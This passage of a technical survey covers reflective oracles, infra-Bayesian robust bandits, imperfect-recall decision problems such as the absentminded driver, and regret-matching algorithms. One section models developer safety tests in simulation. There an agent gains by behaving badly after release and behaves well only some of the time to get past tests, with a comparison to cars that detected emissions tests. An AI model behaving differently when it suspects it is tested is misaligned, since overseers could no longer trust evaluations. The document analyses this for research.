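Leike and colleagues study environments with finitely many possible rewards, where exact ties can occur, and make use of the ties. Their construction relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may itself query the oracle. A reflective oracle obeys these rules:

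- If the program outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

The last rule prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer, so any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules then allow any answer. The man in Damascus also escapes his paradox by randomising.

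An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let V(a) and V(b) be their long-run values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(a)-V(b)\big)$$

does so with probability above 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, and the oracle can randomise only if the two are equally good. Programs with access to the oracle can therefore carry out optimal policies for every environment that such programs can compute. They can also carry out Bayesian learning over the whole class of these environments. An environment that contains other Bayesian learners of the same kind is thus itself in the class, and each learner has a grain of truth.

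Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies if every player knows the game and knows that the others are Bayesian. Without that knowledge, Bayesian players can keep playing suboptimally forever. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, although each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither tries, because each has a prior under which deviating probably leads to a reward of 0 forever.

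Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable environment, even if the players don't know the game. The players may still respond badly to histories that never occur, since they can't learn about them.

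No program can replace the oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one in the limit. At stage k, it searches for a table of approximate answers to the first k queries that is consistent when every program runs for k steps, and it backtracks if it finds none. Ten queries already allow about $10^{30}$ tables, so the search can require a great deal of computation. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. By contrast, the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues needs little more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

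Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still describe finding a general and natural class as an open problem, and treat reflective oracles as progress towards it. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a solution. A best response takes the other players' policies as given, so when the predictor is a player rewarded for accuracy, two-boxing in front of an empty box is an equilibrium, and it earns the agent only 5.

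### Hypotheses that leave something open

A learner can also use hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the second urn less than the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. If a bet pays 100 and the probability of drawing red from the second urn is q, the bets on the two colours are worth 100q and 100(1 − q). These add up to 100, so no value of q makes both worth less than 50.

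A credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, can represent such beliefs. If q can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that range, both bets are worth 40.

Kosoy applies this to bandit problems, at first under the name of imprecise bandits and later as robust bandits. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each option x, which this literature calls an arm. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set under h*. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from this distribution and receives the reward r(x, y). The guaranteed value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over all the distributions in its credal set. The best guarantee under a hypothesis h is the highest guaranteed value of any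 arm:

$$V_h=\max_x\,\min_{Q\in h(x)}\,\mathbb E_Q\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The regret over T rounds, here called robust regret, compares the learner with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis:

$$TV_{h^*}-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t).$$

### Two arms with reward intervals

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives a small example. Arm A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round, for any reason. Arm A guarantees 0.3 and arm B guarantees 0.4, so a learner who knows the intervals plays B. If the probabilities happen to stay constant, this learner gets the following per round:

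| Probability for A | Probability for B | Reward | Robust regret | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the middle row, the learner never switches to the better arm but has no robust regret, because its hypothesis does not guarantee more than 0.4.

The learner has something to learn if it doesn't know which arm has which interval, though the best guarantee is 0.4 either way. It can play B, track how far its total reward falls short of 0.4 per round, and switch to A for good if the shortfall reaches 200. Over 10,000 rounds, its robust regret is then at most about 200, or 0.02 per round, if B is the worse arm. If B is the better arm, the learner switches by chance in fewer than one run in 10,000. Over $T$ rounds, chance fluctuations grow like $\sqrt T$, so the permitted shortfall, and therefore the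 regret, must grow at about that rate. The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to as long as B's rewards average at least 0.4.

With finitely many arms, Exp3 already achieves low robust regret. The arm with the best guarantee would have had an expected reward of at least $V_{h^*}$ in every round, so the best fixed arm would have earned at least $TV_{h^*}$ in total, in expectation. Low external regret, which Exp3 has, therefore implies low robust regret.

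### Infinitely many arms

Exp3's regret bound grows with the number of arms, so learning with infinitely many arms requires some structure. Other methods for adversarial bandits assume that the reward in each round depends on the arm in a regular way, whereas Kosoy assumes only that the credal sets depend on the arm in a regular way.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average, while the split depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A small change to the lights could make many drivers change destination. The city only has to learn the average totals for this neighbourhood and for one crossing road. It can then choose the lights for the worst possible split, which sends all the leisure traffic through the intersection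 where that traffic waits longer.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the learner gets roughly the guaranteed reward. If it doesn't fit, the learner can discard a substantial part of the set, which cannot happen often. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, the robust regret grows like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. It grows only logarithmically if the hypotheses that recommend bad arms also predict clearly different outcomes for those arms.

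The linear structure requires a hypothesis to restrict average outcomes by equations. Inequalities can be much harder to learn from. Kosoy constructs a family of problems, with arms in D dimensions, whose limiting case restricts the average outcome only to one side of a plane. The regret there must grow at least like

$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

With D = 21, the exponent is 0.9. The intervals in the two-arm example are also inequalities, but they cause no difficulty because there are only two arms.

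Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to general classes of hypotheses. They define a quantity that measures how much regret a learner must accept while its observations cannot separate the remaining hypotheses, and show that it determines which classes allow regret to grow like a power of T below 1. For linear robust bandits, they reduce the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. For tasks with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they obtain a regret of order

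$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

compared with an earlier bound of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new bound is better for large T, but with 100 states, two actions and ten steps, this takes about 200 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy don't give an efficient algorithm.

### Learning in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm x to the average outcome y. The equations must also not be close to a case where their solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes, since a small error would then change the credal set greatly.

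The simpler algorithm combines arm and outcome into one vector, (1, x, y), which the true equations confine to a subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it treats as possible, which starts small and grows with experience. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, the learner plays that arm. Otherwise, it finds each arm's lowest reward among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid and plays the arm for which this is highest. It repeats the chosen arm for a block of n rounds, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome lies outside it.

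Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n blocks cause one. Such a block can cost up to order n. In any other block, the learner gets nearly what it hoped for and loses about $\sqrt n$ to noise. The total is therefore of order

$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, when n is about $T^{2/3}$.

The faster algorithm can respond before a block ends if the outcomes are already far from what it expected. It also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, with a penalty of λ times their squared distance in the norm the ellipsoid defines. The learner ends a block once n times the squared distance of the average outcome reaches 1. This gives only about log T blocks. Each block adds about λ to the regret, and noise adds about 1/λ per round. With λ at about $\sqrt T$, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms,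 and no learner can achieve a better rate. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, which found it from their notes on the earlier work.

The computationally difficult step is choosing the arm, which requires maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to convert the inner minimum into a maximum. This gives a quadratic problem whose number of constraints stays fixed as the dimensions grow, and a known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

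Small changes to the setting make efficient learning impossible under standard assumptions:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope with many corners, such as a cube.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak encode the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each arm assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every node, and an arm with the highest guarantee reveals the best division. A fast learning algorithm could therefore solve this problem by playing against a simulated adversary. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where learning is hard even though finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy.

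The simplex is a serious exception, because the probability distributions over any finite set of outcomes form a simplex. The efficient algorithm therefore doesn't cover the ordinary case in which one of several outcomes occurs, unless the number of arms is small enough for Exp3.

### How a hypothesis can include a predictor

Robust bandits belong to a larger theory called infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities where it has grounds for a prior and otherwise assumes the worst. What it does in Newcomb's problem depends on how its hypotheses describe the predictor and on what it treats as an option. In the running example, the guaranteed rewards per round are:

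| Predictor | Options | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the action | Single actions | 10 | 5 |
| Is right at least 95 per cent of the time | Single actions | 9.5 | 5 |
| Reads the policy | Single actions | 0 | 5 |
| Reads the policy | Whole policies | 10 | 5 |
| Expects a repetition | Single actions | 0 | 5 |
| Expects a repetition | Blocks of ten rounds | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's policy, but the agent's hypothesis refers only to single actions. The hypothesis then allows the box to be full or empty whatever the agent does. An agent that plans for the worst case assumes the box is empty and takes both boxes. If the agent chooses among whole policies instead, its hypothesis can include the link between policy and prediction.

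The theory needs a further assumption when the reward depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts 10 in the second box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so always finds the box full and earns 10. But suppose the hypothesis excludes only histories in which the agent visibly contradicts the prediction. An empty box then remains possible for every agent, because an agent facing an empty box cannot disprove a prediction about what it would do with a full one. One-boxing on seeing a full box therefore guarantees at most 5. Always two-boxing also guarantees 5, so the agent has no reason to one-box.

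This problem goes away if the box has a small chance of being full regardless of the prediction. An agent that one-boxes when faced with a full box will then sometimes contradict the prediction that it would two-box. If the theory assigns unlimited reward to histories that contradict the prediction, the worst case can no longer involve that wrong prediction. A designer can also avoid the problem by directly specifying the consequences of each whole policy.

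### Updating without abandoning the plan

Agents that assume the worst can change their minds in harmful ways when they learn something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 100 if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, and another pays 100 if it is black or yellow. The first guarantees an average of 33.3 and the second 66.7, so the agent plans to take the second. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply conditions each distribution it considers possible, the first bet still guarantees 33.3, but the second guarantees nothing, since there may be no black balls, so the agent would switch to the first.

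Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of what the unrealised possibilities were worth. Each element of the agent's belief is a probability measure μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b.$$

After an observation, the agent removes the excluded outcomes from the measure and adds their expected reward to the offset. If y balls are yellow, the offset is 100y/90. The second bet is worth 100(60 − y)/90 + 100y/90 = 66.7 for every y, while the first may be worth only 33.3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

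### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports the first working implementation, for problems with a single state. As mentioned earlier, its agent changes from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy α passes 0.55. The opaque box in this version holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1, so with the predictor's rule given earlier, the average reward is

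$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)p+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+(20\alpha-11)\,p.$$

The agent's expected payoff increases with p, its probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. More generally, one-boxing is better when the accuracy exceeds 1/2 plus half the ratio of the transparent box's contents to the opaque box's full contents. Because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, the experiment confirms that the representation works but doesn't test whether the agent can learn about a predictor.

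The agent does learn in the paper's trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but none over whether the world is risky. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents that have a prior over whether the world is risky and either maximise expected reward greedily or use Thompson sampling.

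| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
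| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which 1 per cent of pulls of the trapped arm cause a catastrophe. Each pull of that arm then loses the agent 9.6 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once in a risky world. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior keep pulling it until a catastrophe happens, which has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 100 rounds.

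The wrong prior in this comparison is extreme. If the probability of a risky world is ρ, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10ρ on average and the other 0.3. A greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which therefore avoids the trap whenever ρ is above 4 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent protects a designer who estimates ρ at below 4 per cent when the true probability is far higher, but not one whose estimate is merely inaccurate.

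When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads it to play the worse arm in almost every round. It loses 0.4 each time, so its median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Even counting the one risky world in a hundred, the better arm yields 0.6 on average, twice as much as the other.

### Is a guaranteed value the right standard?

Robust regret is a weaker standard than external regret, and sometimes a weaker standard is necessary. Appel and Kosoy mention multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, whereas regret against the guaranteed value need not. But low robust regret means little if the guaranteed value is itself low. The hypothesis that anything can happen, for example, is always true but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. A learner still needs a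 true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful, so realizability is still required in a weaker form.

How cautious the learner is depends on its other hypotheses. In the two-arm example, an agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of intervals plays B forever, even if A keeps yielding 0.7. The paper defends this behaviour because an adversary might make A look attractive and then lower its reward. However, Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low robust regret under every hypothesis in its class must earn about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also includes the hypothesis that A always yields 0.7 on average, the learner must discover this if it is true. Adding hypotheses usually makes the class harder to learn.

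The same reasoning would change the behaviour in the trap bandit over a longer period. A learner that knows which arm gives more reward could try that arm up to 500 times and stop at the first catastrophe. In a risky world, it loses about 950 on average and misses the danger in fewer than one run in a hundred. In a safe world, it gains 0.4 in every round, or 400,000 over a million rounds. Minimising robust regret over both hypotheses therefore favours the experiment. The agent in the paper avoids it because it maximises the worst case in each round. But the calculation assumes that the learner can continue after a catastrophe. If the first one ends the game, the learner loses every later reward.

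## Agents that may be deciding in several places at once

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. If neither the agent nor the copy can tell which of the two it is, the same policy governs both choices. Similar situations arise when an agent forgets what it has already done, or when a developer tests a program in a simulation before releasing it. Game theorists call these decision problems with imperfect recall, because the agent at one decision point lacks information that it had at another. A set of decision points that the agent can't tell apart is an information set, and the agent has to use the same action probabilities at all of them.

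### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits to get home. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember having passed one. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

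A driver who never randomises will plan to continue at every exit, because this earns 1 and always leaving earns 0. But on reaching an exit, the driver should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected.

Randomising improves the plan without removing the puzzle. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the average reward is

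$$U(c)=4c(1-c)+c^2=4c-3c^2,$$

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. With this plan, the driver meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so any given exit is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose the driver now reconsiders and asks which probability q to use at both exits. If this is the first exit, q earns 4q − 3q², and if it is the second, q earns 4 − 3q. The weighted average is

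$$\tfrac35(4q-3q^2)+\tfrac25(4-3q),$$

which is highest at q = 1/3, half of what the driver had planned.

This calculation counts the second exit twice, once as a later consequence of the choice at the first exit and once as the choice the driver may be making now. The driver can avoid this in two ways. One is to consider changing only the current choice while keeping to the plan at the other exit. Continuing is then worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or 1.6 on average. Leaving is worth 0 and 4, which also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change. The other is to consider changing both choices but count each trip only once. The average reward is then U(q) again, so 2/3 is still best.

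In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry concluded that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road, but that there is no paradox. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also treats the inconsistency as only apparent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, restating that their aim was to point out flaws in the standard model of such problems.

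### CDT and EDT equilibria

The two ways of reconsidering correspond to causal and evidential decision theory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define an equilibrium for each:

- In a CDT equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing its action at one decision point while following its policy everywhere else, including at other points in the same information set. It weights each point by how often its policy leads there.
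- In an EDT equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing its action probabilities at every point in one information set at once, while keeping its policy in the other information sets. It counts each possible course of events once, however often that course passes through the information set.

The two weightings generalise rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of earlier awakenings. "Thirders" say she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because they count awakenings, while "halvers" say 1/2.

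CDT equilibria have a simple meaning for someone who plans the whole policy in advance. Let U(μ) be the overall expected reward of policy μ, and let μ(a) be the probability of action a in some information set I. Then

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu(a)}=\sum_{h\in I}\Pr(h\mid\mu)\,V(h,a),$$

where Pr(h | μ) is the probability of reaching decision point h, and V(h, a) is the expected reward from taking a at h and following μ afterwards. The right-hand side is the CDT agent's valuation of a, apart from a factor that is the same for every action.

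This holds because U adds up the rewards of all possible courses of events, each multiplied by the probabilities of the actions along the way. If the planner raises μ(a) by a small amount δ, the probability of a rises at every point in the information set. By the product rule, the effect on U is the sum of the effects of raising it at each point separately, plus terms of order δ² for changes at several points together. A CDT agent considers exactly these single-point changes, so its equilibria are the policies from which no small shift of probability increases U to first order. Optimisation theorists call such policies Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points.

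Every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a driver who passes up to three exits and earns 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. A driver who always leaves earns 0. Continuing once doesn't help, because the driver will leave at the second exit, so always leaving is a CDT equilibrium. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a coin at every exit earns 0.75 on average. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected reward is 6c²(1 − c). Its slope at c = 0 is zero because the driver has to continue twice to gain anything.

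### A predictor that runs a copy

Suppose the predictor in the running example runs one copy of the agent and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. The copy and the original follow the same policy but draw their actions separately. The box is therefore full with probability p, and the average reward is 5 + 5p, as with a predictor that reads the policy. But the agent decides in two places. If it is the copy, one-boxing fills the box and earns the original agent 10 more. If it is the original, one-boxing gives up 5. Each decision occurs once per round, so an agent that takes both into account finds one-boxing ahead by 10 − 5 = 5, which is the slope of 5 + 5p. Always one-boxing is the only CDT equilibrium.

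An agent that ignores the copy counts only the loss of 5 and moves towards two-boxing. Starting from p = 0.5, a single update makes regret matching one-box all the time if it receives each action's value summed over both decision points, but two-box all the time if it receives only the values from the original's choice.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses a simulated copy of the agent to argue that CDT can recommend one-boxing without backward causation. The copy decides before the predictor fills the box, so its choice affects what the predictor puts in it.

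The argument requires the copy to care about what the original receives, because the copy itself gets no money. If the copy values the original's reward at w times what the original does, one-boxing as the copy is worth 10w, which exceeds the loss of 5 only if w is above 1/2. If the copy cares only about its own winnings, it is indifferent, so the best policy depends only on the original's choice and is to two-box.

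The agent must also consider it likely enough that it is the copy. If that probability is x, and the copy fully shares the original's interests, one-boxing is better when

$$10x>5(1-x),\quad\text{that is, when } x>\tfrac13.$$

With Nozick's million-dollar prize, x needs to be only about 0.1 per cent. But if the agent can tell whether it is the copy, it can one-box as the copy and two-box as the original, and earn 15. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did something similar by detecting emissions tests.

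Critics can object that a predictor need not run a copy. If it calculates p from the source code without running anything that makes a decision, the average reward is still 5 + 5p, but there is only one decision point and CDT again recommends two-boxing. Appealing to a copy therefore reconciles CDT with the best policy only when the predictor runs one.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

To find the best policy, an agent has to maximise U, a polynomial in the action probabilities. Any such polynomial is also the expected reward of some problem with imperfect recall, so solving these problems is as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

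Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows the difficulty with a reduction from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of logical clauses can all be true. Each clause contains three variables, and for each variable the agent has one information set in which it answers "true" or "false". Chance picks a clause, and the agent answers for its three variables in turn without remembering which clause it is in or what it has already answered. It earns 1 if the answers make the clause true, so it can average 1 only if some assignment makes every clause true. Approximation is also hard, because for any fixed error below 1/8, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy earns a target amount or every policy falls short of it by at least that error.

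CDT equilibria are easier to find. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the policy in the direction that increases U fastest, comes within ε of one in time polynomial in 1/ε. No such method exists for EDT equilibria in general unless NP = ZPP, which most researchers doubt. When the agent has only one information set, an EDT equilibrium is the best policy, so the two are equally hard to find. But Tewolde and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method exists if the number of actions in each information set is bounded.

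A CDT equilibrium can be much worse than the best policy. When an agent plays the coordination game described earlier against its own copy, the CDT equilibria are the game's three ratifiable policies. The worst of them chooses action a with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3, while always choosing a earns 2. An EDT agent would change both choices together, so its only equilibrium is to always choose a.

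An agent that considers a whole information set at once can still fail to coordinate choices that lie in different information sets. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice and forgets its first move before making the second. It earns 1 for going left twice, 100 for going right twice and nothing otherwise. Going left twice is an equilibrium under both theories, because changing either move alone loses the 1.

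The way an algorithm updates its policy also affects which equilibrium it finds. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper, described below, the expected reward is 16x²(1 − x)², where x is the probability of choosing A. An agent would face this reward if it made four indistinguishable choices and earned 16 for choosing A, A, B and B in that order. The best policy is x = 1/2, which earns 1 on average. Regret matching gives all the probability to one action after its first update, unless it starts exactly at 1/2 or at an extreme. The reward's slope is zero at both extremes, so the algorithm stays there and earns nothing. Gradient ascent with small steps reaches 1/2 if it starts close enough.

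### Regret matching as an optimiser

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems, the largest of which has a decision tree with about 23 million nodes. Twenty of the problems model safety tests in simulation. In 23 others, the agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors, and for privacy reasons must forget anyone who turned out to be unsuitable. The remaining 18 are randomly generated.

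In one of their simple simulation tests, the agent earns 10 for bad behaviour after its release and 1 for good behaviour. The developer may test it up to twice first, each time with probability 4/5, and the agent earns nothing if it behaves badly in a test. If it behaves well with probability g, its average reward is

$$\left(0.2+0.16g+0.64g^2\right)(10-9g).$$

An agent that ignores the tests always behaves badly and earns 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which earns 2.43. Always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium. If such an agent behaved well once, it would gain 1.6 on average because it might get past a first test, but lose 1.8 on average because it might already have been released.

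Regret matching treats each information set as a separate player whose rewards are the slopes of U. The researchers also tested RM+, a variant that resets negative regrets to zero after each update. The alternatives included projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the slope and then moves to the nearest valid policy; AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes; and the commercial solver Gurobi, which looks for the global optimum. Regret matching needs no tuning of learning rates or other settings, whereas the researchers reported the fastest of four learning rates for gradient descent and the fastest of 27 settings for AMSGrad.

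| Percentage of the 61 problems | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | Regret matching | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm converged | 27.9 | 72.1 | 98.4 | 83.6 | 90.2 |
| Algorithm found the highest value of any tested | 36.1 | 44.3 | 60.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 |

The differences in speed varied greatly. These are typical results for large problems and for one that Gurobi could still solve, with the reward in brackets:

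| Problem | Gurobi | Gradient descent | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 34,000 nodes | 1 h 42 min (10.44) | 4.9 s (10.44) | 2.8 s (10.44) |
| Simulation, 4 million nodes | no result | 45 min (14.01) | 7 min (14.01) |
| Search, 2.2 million nodes | no result | did not converge (16.20) | 3 h 13 min (16.36) |
| Random, 23 million nodes | no result | 3 h 37 min (0.94) | 23 min (0.96) |

Tewolde and colleagues write that the advantage of regret matching is often several orders of magnitude, but in the simulation tests it was much smaller, and gradient descent was sometimes faster. All the gradient-based methods reached the same reward in those tests. They found the global optimum in every simulation and search problem that Gurobi finished, but did less well in some random problems. In one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before its time ran out, while RM+ settled at 0.65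 and gradient descent reached 0.55.

### Why low regret doesn't explain the results

Tewolde and colleagues use regret matching to find good policies and do not rely on its regret guarantee. They keep the last policy it produces, whereas the guarantee in zero-sum games concerns the average. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, show that low regret alone says nothing about reaching a CDT equilibrium. Suppose a learner cycles through four values of x, where the reward function has these slopes:

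| x | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The slopes add up to zero, and so do the products of x and slope. Measured by these slopes, no fixed x would have done better, so the learner has no regret. Yet the reward rises or falls steeply at every point the learner visits, and the learner never gets near an equilibrium. If the reward function were concave, a learner with no regret would find the best policy, but in problems with imperfect recall the reward function often isn't concave.

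RM+ therefore needs its own convergence proof. For a fixed set of slopes, each update improves the policy by at least the square of the possible gain divided by the sum of the regrets. Since the regrets grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, the improvements can't become negligible too soon. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to prove that RM+ comes within ε of a CDT equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. With several information sets, this rate may require starting with suitable positive regrets, and for the usual start from zero the guarantee weakens to order 1/ε⁸ updates. In practice RM+ does far better than these guarantees, reaching an accuracy of one in a million within 6,000 updates in 55 of the 61 problems.

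Ordinary regret matching has no comparable guarantee. An action that does badly at first can build up a very negative regret, and the algorithm won't try it again until later gains have cancelled this out. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a two-player game with identical payoffs, equivalent to one agent with two information sets, in which each good action becomes useful only after a long period of doing badly. With 11 actions per player, their bound implies that play takes more than 600 million rounds to get close to a Nash equilibrium. Meanwhile, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria at the usual rate. RM+ avoids the delay because it resets negative regrets to zero.

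These results assume that the algorithm sees the exact slope for every action. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether they extend to bandit feedback.

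## Comparison with theories of a single rational choice

CDT and EDT apply to an agent that chooses only once. Such an agent has no earlier rounds to learn from, but it can change its mind before it acts. Some philosophers model this deliberation with equations much like those of a learning algorithm. Others argue from the long run that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers end up richer. How far either approach can connect learning to a single choice depends on what else changes when the choice is repeated.

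### Deliberation as learning

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the standard model of deliberation from 1982 onwards. The agent assigns each act a probability, which is its confidence that it will choose that act. It calculates the expected utility of each act from its current beliefs and raises the probability of the better one. It then treats this change as evidence about the state of the world and evaluates the acts again.

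*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) follows such a deliberation in the *Death in Damascus* problem. As a numerical example, suppose surviving is worth 10 and the man believes that Death's book is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city he goes to. If he expects to go to Aleppo with probability x, he thinks the book names Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. For a CDT agent, going to Aleppo is then worth 9 − 8x and staying in Damascus is worth 1 + 8x. Suppose he starts out fairly sure that he will stay, and at each step changes x in favour of the better option by a tenth of the difference between the two values.

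| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Probability that the book names Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

At first the man expects Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks much better. Once he leans towards Aleppo, he expects Death there, and Damascus looks better. Each swing is 60 per cent as large as the one before, and x approaches 1/2, where both cities are worth 5. With smaller steps, x would approach 1/2 without overshooting.

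A full-feedback learner moves in much the same way when Death reads its policy, but the learner receives a real reward in every round. A learner that swung like this would risk its life five times, whereas the deliberator risks nothing by changing his mind. The deliberator also learns nothing about Death. If Death always goes to Aleppo, he still ends up undecided and survives half the time, while Hedge would learn to stay in Damascus.

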